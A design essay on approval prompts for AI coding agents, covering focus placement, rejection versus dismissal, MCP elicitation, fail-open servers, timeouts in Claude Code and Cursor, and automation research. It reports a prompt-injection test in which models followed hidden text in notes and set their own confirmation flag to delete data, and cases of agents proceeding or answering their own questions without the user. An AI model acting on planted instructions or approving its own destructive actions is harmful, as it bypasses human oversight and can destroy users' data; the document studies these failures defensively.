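Stray input can also come from software. Another fix in the release, which Anthropic dates to the week of 15 to 19 June 2026, addressed this problem. Claude Code had treated the output of scheduled tasks, and of webhooks (messages that one program sends another automatically when something happens), as keyboard input. In auto mode, where software reviews actions that would otherwise go to the user, such a message could approve a pending action. Claude Code now classifies these messages as task notifications, which cannot approve anything.

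A neutral dialog would not have prevented this fault, because no approver was involved. The host application has to record where each input came from and accept an approval only from a control that a person operates. In version 2.1.205, Anthropic added a statement to background task notifications that no human input has occurred, so that made-up approvals in the session's transcript have no effect. This statement is useful as a second safeguard, but it works only if the model takes it into account, whereas a check in the host application does not depend on the model.

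### Where the keyboard should start

A dialog that opens with no answer selected must still give people who navigate by keyboard a starting point. That starting point is the keyboard focus, the place on the screen where keystrokes take effect. On a web page, pressing Enter or the space bar activates whichever button has focus. A screen reader, which reads the screen aloud for blind users, also starts from the focused element. If focus stays on the page behind the dialog, these users may not know that the dialog has opened.

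The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, therefore requires focus to move into the dialog. W3C's *Dialog (Modal) Pattern* gives different advice for different content:

- If the content has lists, tables or several paragraphs, or is so long that focusing a button would scroll its beginning out of view, focus should start on text at the top.
- If the dialog is the final step in something hard to reverse, such as deleting data, focus may belong on the least destructive action.
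- If the dialog only gives information or continues a process, focus may belong on the most frequently used button, such as "OK".

The test-accounts dialog fits both the first and the second description because it contains a long list of files and concerns a permanent deletion. W3C calls starting on the text "advisable" and says starting on the least destructive action "may be advisable", so its wording slightly favours starting on the text.

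W3C's *Alert Dialog Example* (2018) shows the simpler case, a dialog for confirming that the user wants to discard all their notes. Focus starts on "No". The request is a single sentence, so a screen reader can announce all of it together with the button.

In *Where to Put Focus When Opening a Modal Dialog*, accessibility specialist Roselli (2025) rejects any universal rule. For long or surprising content, Roselli recommends starting on the dialog itself or its heading, and warns that someone who lands on "I agree" may press it by accident as the dialog appears. Where people must make a choice, Roselli puts focus on the option that leaves them no worse off. *How to Build WAI-ARIA Modal Alert Dialogs*, a guide from the accessibility company Deque, is less sure about focusing on text and considers it more logical to start on the first element the keyboard can reach.

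| Starting point | Accidental Enter or space | What a screen-reader user meets first | Deliberate rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approve" | Deletes the rows | The approve button | Move to "Reject", then press it |
| "Reject" | Refuses the request | The reject button, possibly after the list | One press |
| Heading, no active key | Does nothing | The start of the request | Move to "Reject", then press it |

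In the test-accounts dialog, the heading is the best place for initial focus. A screen-reader user hears the agent's request before reaching either button, and a stray keystroke neither approves nor rejects it. Rejecting takes one more keystroke than it would if focus started on "Reject", but approving takes at least as many keystrokes as rejecting.

Enter could still trigger "Approve" from anywhere in the dialog, even when focus is on the heading, which would spoil this design. Another mistake would be to make the 37 file names links between the heading and the buttons, because a keyboard user would have to tab through them all to reach the buttons. Placing "Reject" and then "Approve" directly after a short summary, with the file list below, avoids the extra tabbing.

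The summary also helps people who use screen readers. W3C's *Alert and Message Dialogs Pattern*, which covers prompts that confirm an action, requires developers to link the dialog to its message so that assistive software can announce it. But a screen reader reads linked text as one unbroken string, which would make 37 file names hard to follow. The developer can link only the summary, "Delete 1,204 rows and edit 37 files", and leave the list for the user to explore.

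### Whether "Reject" may be preselected

Putting keyboard focus on "Reject" preselects an answer, because pressing Enter then refuses the request. The best argument for allowing this exception is the same as the argument for making approval take more effort, which is that a mistaken refusal usually causes only a delay. A preselected "Reject" also cannot record an approval the user never gave, as Planet49's pre-ticked box could.

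Preselecting refusal can also distort choices, possibly more than preselecting "Approve". White cites an organ-donation study in which 79% of participants agreed to donate when they had to choose with nothing selected. Preselecting donation raised that to 82%, and preselecting refusal lowered it to 42%. White adds that later research has found smaller and less consistent effects. The cookie experiments also suggest that defaulting to refusal affects choices. When Utz and colleagues gave visitors equally styled "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more of them accepted than declined, but almost nobody accepted everything when the notice had boxes that started empty. Some of that difference may not be due to the default, because the first notice offered a single choice and the second offered several.

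In an agent's dialog, a bias toward refusal would lower the legitimate approval rate, which could be serious where refusing is the harmful answer. Roselli gives the example of a user who accidentally declines a free kidney. Similarly, an agent might ask to cancel a faulty clean-up job that will delete customer records at midnight, and a stray "Reject" would let the job run. Approval is the least destructive action there, but putting the initial focus on "Approve" would let a stray keystroke authorize a tool call. If focus starts on the heading, the host application doesn't have to guess which answer is safer.

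Preselecting "Reject" is a reasonable fallback but a poor general rule. It suits short requests that the agent can easily repeat, and terminal menus that cannot open without a highlighted row. Even then, the host application should not assume that every refusal is deliberate. Roselli suggests that designers ask whether they track how quickly people close a dialog. A "Reject" that arrives a tenth of a second after the dialog opens is probably a stray keystroke, so the host application can hold the action and show the request again before telling the agent that the user objected.

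## Closing the dialog is not approval

A developer may close the test-accounts dialog without pressing "Approve" or "Reject". They might press Escape to reread an earlier message, or click on the window behind it.

Closing the dialog leaves the 1,204 rows in place, just as a rejection would. But a rejection means that the developer objects to this deletion, while closing the dialog means only that they have not decided, so the host application may show the request again later.

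In borderline cases, the label determines whether an action is a rejection or a dismissal. If a row in a terminal menu reads "No (Esc)", pressing Escape is a rejection. "Not now" postpones the decision, so it counts as a dismissal even though the developer pressed a button. "Cancel" is a poor label because it could mean "cancel the deletion" or "close this window". If the agent needs approval to cancel a faulty clean-up job, "Cancel" could even mean yes.

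### Three answers in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between host applications and the outside programs, called servers, that offer tools to a model. In the test-accounts example, the model could reach the company's database through such a server. When a server needs input from the user during a tool call, it can send a question for the host application to relay, a feature called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, defines three possible values for the reply.

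| Answer | What the person did | What the server should do | Test-accounts example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Pressed a button such as "Submit" or "Confirm" | Process the answer | Delete the rows |
| Decline | Pressed "Reject", "Decline" or "No" | Handle the refusal, for example by offering alternatives | Keep the rows and offer to list the matching accounts |
| Cancel | Closed the dialog, clicked outside it or pressed Escape | Handle the dismissal, for example by asking again later | Keep the rows and ask again when the developer returns |

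The specification also counts a browser that failed to load as a "cancel", so a server can receive this response when nobody has seen the question. A server should therefore not treat "cancel" as a sign that the user was reluctant. Servers must handle "decline", "cancel" and a host application that fails to process the question. Host applications must give the user clear ways to decline and to cancel.

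The November 2025 revision had the same three answers, but servers now receive them differently. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a server used to send its question over a connection it held open. Now it ends the call with a result marked "input required", and the host application sends the original call again with the answer attached. If the developer never answers, the host never sends the second call, so a server that deletes only when the second call carries an acceptance deletes nothing. Supabase, which hosts databases, expects to use the new method to confirm queries that would delete data.

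The server still has to read the answer that comes with the second call. If it treated the retry itself as permission, it would delete the rows even when the developer chose "decline". Checking for "accept" is not enough if the form also contains a checkbox labelled "Delete these rows". A developer who leaves the box empty and presses "Submit" sends "accept" without agreeing to the deletion. Host applications that support default values should fill them in before the user sees the form, so a server that sets this checkbox to "yes" by default has preselected the deletion. It is safer to ask one question and let the user answer it with the buttons.

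An "accept" also doesn't prove that the user completed the action, or even saw the question. When the question sends the user to an outside web page, for instance to make a payment, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, and they may never finish there. Model Context Protocol's *elicitation* documentation for its Python toolkit also warns that if the program on the other side is itself an agent, it may generate the response without asking anyone. The toolkit raises an error when an "accept" arrives without data or with data in the wrong form, but a well-formed answer from a model would pass that check.

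### What a yes-or-no interface loses

Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude has only two results for a permission request, allow and deny. The sample code denies the request on any input but "y", so an "n", an empty line and a half-typed "wait" all get the same result. The agent and the host application lose information they could have used.

If the developer pressed Enter by accident, the agent may drop a task the developer wants, or spend the next ten minutes on an alternative to a plan the developer didn't object to.

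The host application also has no basis for deciding whether to ask again. Treating every denial as a rejection drops requests that the developer meant to come back to, while treating every denial as a dismissal means asking again after someone has said no. Repeated asking does more to undermine refusal, because a person who has to refuse the same deletion five times can allow it by slipping once.

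Logs also become harder to interpret when they count dismissals as rejections. If 100 requests end in 80 approvals, 8 rejections and 12 dismissals, such a log will show 20 refusals, even though people explicitly rejected only 8 requests.

A developer can avoid most of this without changing the toolkit. The message that Claude receives with a denial is free text, so after a dismissal the developer can use it to tell Claude that the user closed the prompt without deciding and that the action did not run. The application can also leave the request pending. If the program cannot keep running until the user answers, it can defer the call, exit and resume later from the saved session.

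### The Windows 10 upgrade prompt

In 2016 Microsoft used pop-up windows to promote a free upgrade to Windows 10 to users of Windows 7 and 8.1. One version had two buttons, "Upgrade Now" and "Upgrade Tonight". To avoid the upgrade, users had to close the window with the red X in its corner, according to Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft's Windows 10 push comes to shove for some users*.

Microsoft then replaced it with a window that announced a time for the upgrade, with a prominent "OK" button and a small link for rescheduling or cancelling. Closing this window left the upgrade scheduled. PCGamesN's *Microsoft altered the X on the free Windows 10 upgrade popup* quoted Microsoft's support page, which told users that after clicking either "OK" or the X they were "all set for the upgrade". CIO's *Microsoft breaks own design rules in dupe-the-user Windows 10 upgrade tactic* pointed out that clicking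 the X had previously cancelled the proposed upgrade.

The change came about because Microsoft had begun to label the upgrade "recommended", and many people had set their computers to accept recommended updates, according to the BBC's *Microsoft accused of Windows 10 upgrade 'nasty trick'*. On this account, the window was a notice about something the user had already authorized. Closing a notice does not normally cancel what it announces, just as closing a calendar reminder does not cancel the meeting.

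An agent's host application can be in the same position. If a standing grant covers deleting the test accounts, the application might announce that the deletion will run at 2 p.m., and a developer who closes the announcement has not withdrawn the grant. But the defence was weak in Microsoft's case, because people who accept recommended updates for security reasons have not clearly agreed to a new operating system, and they had learned to refuse this offer by closing its window. A host application can avoid the problem by making its notices look nothing like its approval dialogs, and by not taking the action when someone closes anything that looks like a question.

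Microsoft first responded by adding another notification, which confirmed the time and gave users one more chance to cancel. At the end of June it changed what the X did. The Register's *No means no* (2016) quoted Terry Myerson, the executive in charge of Windows, as saying that the X on a new dialog would dismiss it and that Microsoft would notify the device again in a few days. The new dialog also had a "Decline free offer" option. According to Microsoft's support page, users who chose that option and confirmed it would get no more of these notifications, while those who clicked the X would see the window every few days until they chose one of the options.

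This is the distinction between rejection and dismissal, although rejecting still took an extra confirmation. It also shows the problem with treating every dismissal as undecided. A person who has closed the same window four times has probably made up their mind, and showing it a fifth time puts pressure on them. Google's Chrome browser limits this repetition. If a user dismisses a website's permission prompt (a request to send notifications, for example) three times, Chrome stops the site from asking for a week. The dismissals limit how often the site may ask but never grant the permission. An agent's host application could similarly move a request that the developer has closed three times to a pending list and keep the deletion on hold.

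Under European data protection law, too, dismissing a request does not count as consent. The preamble to the GDPR states that silence and inactivity are not consent. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent add that scrolling or swiping through a web page is never consent, partly because nobody can reliably distinguish it from ordinary use of the page. In an agent's chat window, the closest equivalent to scrolling is typing the next message while the request is still open. A user who types "Also update the README" below a deletion request has not answered that request.

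### Fail-open and fail-closed

A request can go undecided because the user closes the dialog, the program crashes while the dialog is open, the connection drops, or the agent is running without a screen to show a dialog on. The same program can fail closed in one of these cases, withholding the action, and fail open in another, carrying it out. For example, a database server might keep the rows when the developer cancels but delete them when the host application can't display the question.

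*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the MCP specification states that a human "SHOULD" be able to deny tool calls but does not enforce this. The second case matters because the specification also leaves open whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host application cannot relay its question.

The argument for proceeding is that the host application may have asked already. Yao and colleagues quote the documentation of a server for the mapping program QGIS, which skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". If that were generally true, a second prompt from the server would be redundant. A server also cannot detect whether the host application asked, so one that refuses to act without its own confirmation would sometimes block an action the user had just approved. Whether fail-open servers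 are reasonable therefore depends on how often host applications ask.

### How often nobody asks

Yao and colleagues measured both sides by reading source code. For the servers, they started from the 29,242 GitHub repositories in MCP's official registry and kept 17,554 written in three common programming languages. From these they took the 200 with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and 800 at random from the rest.

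A tool counted as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based program flagged likely candidates, and two language models from different companies independently classified 366 of them. The models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases and on its type of confirmation in 95%. A third model settled the disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools. Two people then checked a sample of 60 without seeing the models' labels and chose the same type of confirmation for 58. In five cases, the models had counted an action as destructive that the people judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

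Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 repositories and found that the flagging program had missed 83% of the destructive ones, so they added the missed tools to the estimate.

| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
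| Asks the user, but runs if it cannot ask (fail-open) | 0.2% |
| Runs only after a person has answered (fail-closed) | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools thus have no confirmation of their own (95% confidence interval 82 to 95). The last two rows are very uncertain because their tools come from only eight repositories.

Yao and colleagues read every repository in the sample that mentioned elicitation to see what servers do when they cannot ask the user. They found 168 tools that ask by default before a destructive action. When the host application cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse to run and 130 still run. Of the 130, 30 proceed without confirmation and 100 fall back on a confirmation flag, an input such as "confirm=true" that the model can set itself.

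A confirmation flag that the model can set itself is no substitute for a person's approval. In a live test with a note-taking server, Yao and colleagues hid an instruction in a list of notes telling the agent to delete an extra note called "tax records 2025". The server required a confirmation flag for the deletion. Even when the hidden text did not mention the flag, the models that tried to delete the note set it themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts. Across all versions of the test, four of the five inexpensive models carried out the hidden instruction in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did.

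Host applications rarely make up for this. Of 41 popular open-source ones, 32 had no approval step by default for an ordinary call to an outside tool, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 toolkits for building agents. Seven prompted before ordinary calls, one decided based on the labels that servers attach to their tools, and one left the decision to a language model. Wang and colleagues found approval in 15 of 21 products, a much higher share, but their survey included commercial coding agents and did not test default behaviour for MCP server calls in the same way.

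A live test also covered two of the host applications with an approval step, Codex and Crush. Both showed a dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the deletion. Codex also failed closed when it ran with no user present, refusing the call because nobody could approve it.

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and determined whether the combination would require a person's approval. In 60.7% of the weighted pairs, it would not. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they judged from documentation, lowered the figure to 47.5%, so the share depends heavily on which applications are included. It is also weak evidence of how often real deletions go unapproved, because it describes combinations of software under default settings, and people use some tools and applications far more than others.

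In 16 of these 25 pairs, the client does not ask for approval, even though fail-open servers proceed on the assumption that it will.

### What the remedies would cost

Yao and colleagues calculated how three changes would affect the same pairs. In the table below, "harmless tools" are those the flagging program marked as suspicious but the models then classified as non-destructive.

| Change, for the 25 applications | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses a destructive call | User gets a question about a harmless tool |
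|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless the tool's label marks it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without an answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying questions achieves little because most destructive tools never send one. Prompting by default closes most of the gap, but it would also ask users about two and a half times as many harmless tools. The remaining 5.4% are unconfirmed tools whose own labels wrongly describe them as harmless or read-only. This figure is too low because the flagging program missed some tools. Including them raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 host applications.

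If every destructive tool failed closed, nothing would run without approval, but seven calls in ten would be refused because the application could not relay the request for approval. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 host applications, the application would ask and the user would approve, but the server would still refuse because it could not detect the approval. Yao and colleagues propose that host applications declare to the server that they obtain human approval. If the declaration is accurate, servers could then refuse only when nobody had asked the user.

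Prompting by default is the most useful of the three changes, though probably less useful than the table suggests. Yao and colleagues count whether a person has to decide, but acknowledge that they do not measure whether the person reads the request. Someone who has just approved several harmless calls may approve the deletion without reading it. For a permanent deletion, a server can also refuse to proceed until the user approves it on a separate web page, which works regardless of what the host application supports. The server can also return a preview of the 1,204 rows without deleting anything.

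### Stopped, late, lost and mismatched requests

A dialog can stay on screen after its request has ended, or close while the request is still waiting for an answer. Joshi gives the most detailed rules for these cases, written as invariants, which should hold however the software is built. The evidence for these rules comes mainly from Joshi's own desktop application, Crewroom. Joshi also tried ten other programs by hand, but didn't record versions or dates.

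Each clause of an invariant carries a tag. Of 83 clauses, 56 are "tested", meaning the clause had passed a test in Crewroom when Joshi recorded the evidence. Another 12 are "believed", and 15 are unresolved or false in Crewroom. Joshi then checked Crewroom against a list of 30 items, without a second rater. Crewroom met 11 items and failed 14. The other five, including the item on approval requests, were not tested. The rules are best read as careful design advice from someone who has seen these failures, with little evidence yet that they hold outside Crewroom.

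Suppose the developer presses "Stop" while the test-accounts dialog is open. Under Joshi's rules, this withdraws every open request, so later answers have no effect. Otherwise the dialog might stay on screen, and a click on "Approve" a minute later would delete rows in a task the developer had already ended. A stop and an approval can also arrive at almost the same moment, so Joshi recommends repeating the test thirty times. Even in Crewroom, one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

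The software should then report to the agent that the run stopped and that nobody refused the deletion. Joshi has seen software report a stopped request as "denied, do not retry", which could keep the agent from proposing a deletion that the developer wants the next day. The report must also be accurate about actions that were already running. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of Crewroom, the model immediately received the message "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion in all three trials. If that command had been the deletion, the message would have led the agent to treat the deleted rows as still there.

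A restart can create a false refusal in a similar way. As the program shuts down, it may answer the open request with "cancel", and after the restart the agent may treat this as a refusal. Joshi lists this as a known failure rather than an invariant. The matching test checks that the request has expired and that the model is told nobody refused it. Joshi leaves open whether a request should survive the restart, as it can in the OpenAI design that saves the state of a paused run. Either approach is safe for the database as long as the deletion waits until the developer answers a new or restored request.

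Two requests can be open at once, for example the deletion and a harmless edit to a help page. If the host application stores only one "current request", a yes that the developer meant for the edit can approve the deletion instead. Joshi prefers giving each request its own ID and refusing any answer whose ID is unknown or has already been answered. To test this, a developer can open two requests, answer the second by its ID, and then send the same answer again. The original answer should affect only the second request, and the repeat should do nothing.

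The IDs that models attach to their tool calls are too unreliable to match approvals to calls. Joshi reports that weak models sometimes send blank or duplicate IDs, and that a model's second attempt at a reply can reuse the IDs of the attempt it replaces. An approval for an abandoned call could then match a new call with different inputs, so the host application should generate its own ID for each approval request.

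## Countdowns and unanswered requests

Suppose the test-accounts dialog opens at noon, just after the developer has gone out for an hour. Nobody has rejected or dismissed the request, and nobody will see it until about one o'clock. The host application's timing rule determines what happens to the 1,204 rows in the meantime.

### Five timing rules

| Rule | Example | What the developer finds at one o'clock | Does silence count as approval? |
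|---|---|---|---|
| Act when time runs out | The deletion runs after 60 seconds | The rows have been gone since 12:01 | Yes |
| Deny when time runs out | The host application withholds the deletion after 60 seconds and tells the agent | The rows are there, and the agent has moved on | No |
| Wait without limit | The dialog stays open | The rows are there, and the agent has done nothing for an hour | No |
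| Delay before "Approve" becomes active | The button does not work for the first two seconds | The result depends on which of the rules above applies as well | No |
| Undo period after the action | The agent deletes at once, and the developer has 30 minutes to restore the rows | The rows are gone, and the chance to restore them ended at 12:30 | Yes, unless somebody approved the deletion first |

Some ordinary automation tools can act without an answer when time runs out. Febooti's *Question dialog* describes a message box that lets an automated task continue with a preset answer if nobody presses a button in time.

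Denying and waiting both protect the rows, as long as the agent learns from the message after a timed denial that nobody answered. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, waits for approval. According to OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness*, the server pauses the turn until the program that shows the dialog responds. That program also has to wait for a person to answer, because if it sent a yes by itself after a minute, the server would receive the same reply as if a person had pressed the button.

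A delay before "Approve" becomes active guards against stray keystrokes and clicks. In *Race Conditions in Security Dialogs* (2004), the browser security researcher Jesse Ruderman described how a website can provoke such a keystroke by asking visitors to type a word and opening an installation dialog while they type. A delay of a second or two is enough to prevent this. A longer delay, which designers sometimes defend as time to read, doesn't ensure that people read the request, because they can look elsewhere while they wait, and nobody can check 1,204 rows in ten seconds. The delay should also restart whenever the developer returns to the window. Otherwise, the button on a request that appeared at noon will already be active when the developer returns at one o'clock, and an accidental keypress could approve it.

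An undo period is valuable after an approval, because the developer may notice the four customers only once they are gone. If it replaces approval, a deletion the developer never agreed to becomes permanent unless they undo it in time, so the period has to be longer than any likely absence. With 30 days instead of 30 minutes, the developer could restore the rows after lunch, but the four customers would have been locked out for an hour, and nobody could unsend an email telling them their accounts were closed. Some features with "undo" in their name delay the action instead of reversing it. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "Send", which is harmless because the user has already approved it.

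### Claude Code's 60-second timer

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, which no longer waited indefinitely for answers to clarifying questions. The developer Olaf Alders traced the new behaviour through the program's code, and nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) retells his analysis. After 60 seconds without a response, Claude Code sent the model a message that the user might be away from the keyboard and that it should proceed using its best judgment. A countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds, and until then the question looked like one that would wait. If a user stepped away partway through an answer, Claude Code submitted the unfinished answer when the time ran out, and the model guessed the rest.

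Permission prompts and plan approvals had no timer, so the article's headline overstates what happened. The test-accounts request would still have been open at one o'clock. But when the timer ran out, the model would have decided whether accounts created by former employees count as test accounts.

nocode.tech argues that the exemption was worth nothing to people who had switched permission prompts off or granted standing permission for commands such as deployment. For them, a question like "staging or production?" was the only point at which the agent still stopped. If the developer in the example had a standing grant for database commands, the model could pick the production database at 12:01 and delete the rows a moment later without any further request. This is a sound objection to the timer, though it is also a reason not to rely on clarifying questions for protection, since the model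 decides whether to ask them at all.

Anthropic routinely lists changes to its question tool in its release notes, but none of the 30 entries for version 2.1.198 mentioned the timer, nor did any of the 24 for the next version. On 2 July, Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour on GitHub as issue 73125, which received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. Within an hour, a commenter had posted an undocumented environment variable (a setting stored outside the program) that controlled the timeout.

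About two days after the report, Anthropic announced in the release notes for version 2.1.200 that questions would "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users could opt into a timeout. The options are 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and never (the default). Tsukuboshi (2026) adds in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a colleague cannot turn it on for everyone through a shared project file. The old environment variables still override the new setting, according to nocode.tech.

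The accounts conflict on how Claude Code picks an answer when the timer runs out. Tsukuboshi writes that it takes whichever option is selected, whereas the message Alders found in the code leaves the choice to the model. The message is the better evidence for version 2.1.198, but Tsukuboshi describes 2.1.200 and later. If Tsukuboshi is right about those versions, a preselected default can become the answer without anyone pressing a key.

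Thariq, the Claude Code team member who built the question tool and added the timer, apologized on the technology forum Hacker News. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and Anthropic's internal feedback on the timer had been good. Thariq said the change should have been opt-in and listed in the release notes. The question tool was never meant to be a safety gate, but Thariq acknowledged that some users had come to treat it as one. Another participant complained that Boris Cherny, also of Anthropic, had contributed to the GitHub issue only by removing the words "extreme danger" from its title.

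The timer relied on the assumption that a silent user was away, which could be wrong. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) is a user's account of a session on 9 July in which Claude Code answered its own questions three times while the user was still thinking about them. Anthropic had already reversed the default by then, so the user was probably running an older version. Sixty seconds is also short for careful people. The volunteers in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, who had nothing else to do, typically needed more than 30 seconds for the most detailed prompt.

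### Questions that expired in Cursor

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar problem that seems to have started as a fault. DevinBaillie (2026), in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, reported that the agent sometimes received the message "Questions skipped by the user" when nobody had skipped anything. A real skip produced the same message, so the agent carried on as if the user had chosen not to answer.

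To find the cause, DevinBaillie left eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours, using four formats twice each. All eight expired, the fastest after 18 minutes and the slowest after 3 hours and 17 minutes. The format that expired after 18 minutes in one run lasted 2 hours and 20 minutes in the other, so the length of the questions did not explain the delay. Two of the eight expired within an hour, so a developer returning from lunch could have found the questions either still open or already expired.

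Cursor's staff traced the fault to connections that dropped after sitting idle. The program then closed the pending question with an empty result, which produced the message about a skip. Because the error-handling code treated "no data" as "skipped", silence could count as an answer without anyone designing a countdown.

People also lost answers while they were at the keyboard. DevinBaillie's questions expired at least once while the user was typing, and clicking "Continue" afterward had no effect. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* describes the same problem and reports that the question panel stayed on screen after the timeout but ignored whatever the user submitted. Staff replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. In three tests the user ran after that reply, the question still timed out when the panel was left untouched, when a few characters had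 been typed, and when an option was selected but not submitted.

The company's explanations differ. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a staff member described the behaviour as a default chosen to suit most users. In *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, staff told skizadi_yahoo that it was a bug and that Cursor should wait. Both could be true at different times, or of different parts of the program. Staff later told DevinBaillie that from version 3.10 onward a question stays open even if the connection drops. DevinBaillie had asked for a separate message for timeouts, but staff did not add one because they had removed the situation that would cause a timeout. The message would still be useful if another fault closed a question early.

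Any product that keeps a timeout should at least stop the countdown when the user selects an option or starts typing. Claude Code submitted half-finished answers and Cursor discarded them, and in both products the agent then acted before the user had decided.

### The case for continuing without an answer

A developer starts an eight-hour job at 10 p.m. and goes to bed. At 10:10 the agent asks which of two names to give a new folder. If it waits for an answer, the developer wakes up and finds only ten minutes of work done. One user who replied to Thariq returned to what should have been an hours-long project and found that Claude had stopped early on to ask a question.

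Guessing can be the better bet even when the agent guesses badly. Let T be the time left in the job, p the chance that the guess is wrong, and k the time needed to clean up after a wrong guess, and assume that a wrong guess spoils all the work that follows it. Waiting loses T for certain. Continuing loses, on average, p × (T + k), so it is better when

> k < T × (1 − p) ÷ p

If 7 hours and 50 minutes remain and one guess in five is wrong, continuing on a guess is better than waiting unless cleaning up after a wrong guess would take more than about 31 hours. If the developer can discard the night's work, clean-up takes almost no time and there is almost nothing to lose by guessing.

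A timed question also gives the developer more say than no question. An agent settles many details of a long job without consulting anyone. If any unanswered question could stall the job, developers have a reason to tell the agent never to ask, and then they can't weigh in even when they are present.

The calculation treats an hour of clean-up by the developer as no worse than an hour of idle time for the agent, though most developers would disagree. It also assumes that clean-up is possible. If the test accounts are deleted without a backup, no amount of time brings the rows back, so k has no upper limit and waiting is better however good the guess is. The argument therefore supports a timer on questions about reversible work, but not on permission prompts.

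Someone also has to decide which questions are minor, and in Codex the model can do this. Mercer (2026) explains in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* that the model can give a question a time limit, after which the program showing the question may answer it by itself. Mercer is a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents. A model that underestimates a question's importance is likely to give it a time limit. Telling the model to leave out the limit works for some users, but others report that it still appears. A request for an official off switch was still open on 31 July 2026.

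OpenClaw's *Ask user*, guidance written for another agent product, reserves questions for decisions that belong to the user and leaves the agent to settle anything with a sensible default. An agent that followed this perfectly would never stall waiting for the user to choose a folder name, and the questions it did ask would be the least suitable for an automatic answer when a timer runs out.

### Reminders, independent work and immediate refusal

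There are three other ways to keep a long job moving.

The simplest way to handle an unanswered request is to send a reminder. If the host application messages the developer's phone at 12:05, while they are at lunch, they may answer from there or at least learn that the agent has stopped. Reminders don't help when the developer is asleep, and people will mute them if they are frequent. They work best for absences of about an hour, when waiting also does the least harm.

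The agent could also continue only with work that doesn't depend on the answer. While the test-accounts request is open, it could list every place in the code that mentions a test account, since reading changes nothing. The 37 file edits are harder to classify because they seem separate from the deletion but remove references to accounts that will still exist if the developer refuses. The agent could prepare them in a separate copy of the files that the developer can discard. Mercer recommends a simpler division that leaves less to the model's judgment. If the user is unavailable, the agent picks the narrowest option for read-only research, but it stops and waits before writing, deleting, making purchases, sending outside messages or widening the scope.

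The host application can also refuse immediately when nobody is present. According to Dreadnode's *Prompts & approvals*, the company's agent software automatically denies both questions and permission requests in its autonomous mode so the agent can continue. For a permission request, this is fail-closed and avoids waiting for an answer, but the agent cannot tell the automatic denial from a person's refusal.

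Refusal protects much less when the request is a clarifying question. An agent that gets no answer about former employees' accounts can still choose an answer itself. Claude Code's timer led to the same result after 60 seconds. Immediate refusal is therefore safe only if actions based on the agent's guess still need approval.

It also depends on knowing whether anybody is there. Joshi separates watched turns, when a person is available to answer, from unwatched ones, such as those started by a schedule. A turn counts as watched only if it carries a mark that comes from a person's own message, so text from another agent can't make it look supervised. Joshi tags this rule "believed" rather than "tested", although Crewroom met the matching item in Joshi's self-assessment. The rule works well for overnight schedules, but not when the developer types a request and then goes to lunch, because that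 turn still counts as watched. If the host application can't tell whether anybody is there, waiting with a reminder is safer than guessing from keyboard inactivity.

### Approval and veto in automation research

Engineers had to choose between requiring approval and allowing a veto long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked ten ways to divide work between a person and a computer, from the person doing everything to the computer acting alone. In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 wording of the scale, a level-5 computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while a level-6 computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out.

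A dialog with a hidden countdown looks like level 5 but works like level 6. People may leave the room thinking nothing will happen until they answer, when they actually need to stay and watch. A clear level-6 screen would show the countdown from the start, state what will happen when it reaches zero, and have a prominent "Stop" button.

Aviation researchers distinguish management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's agreement to act, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot intervenes. The pilots Olson and Sarter surveyed for *Automation Management Strategies* (2000) generally preferred consent, but found exception more attractive when workload was high, time was short or the task was minor. Developers make much the same distinction when they want a timer for folder names but not for deletions.

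Despite their preference, the pilots often failed to withhold consent when they had reason to. For *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction combined incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. The test-accounts request has the same fault, because its search selects four rows too many.

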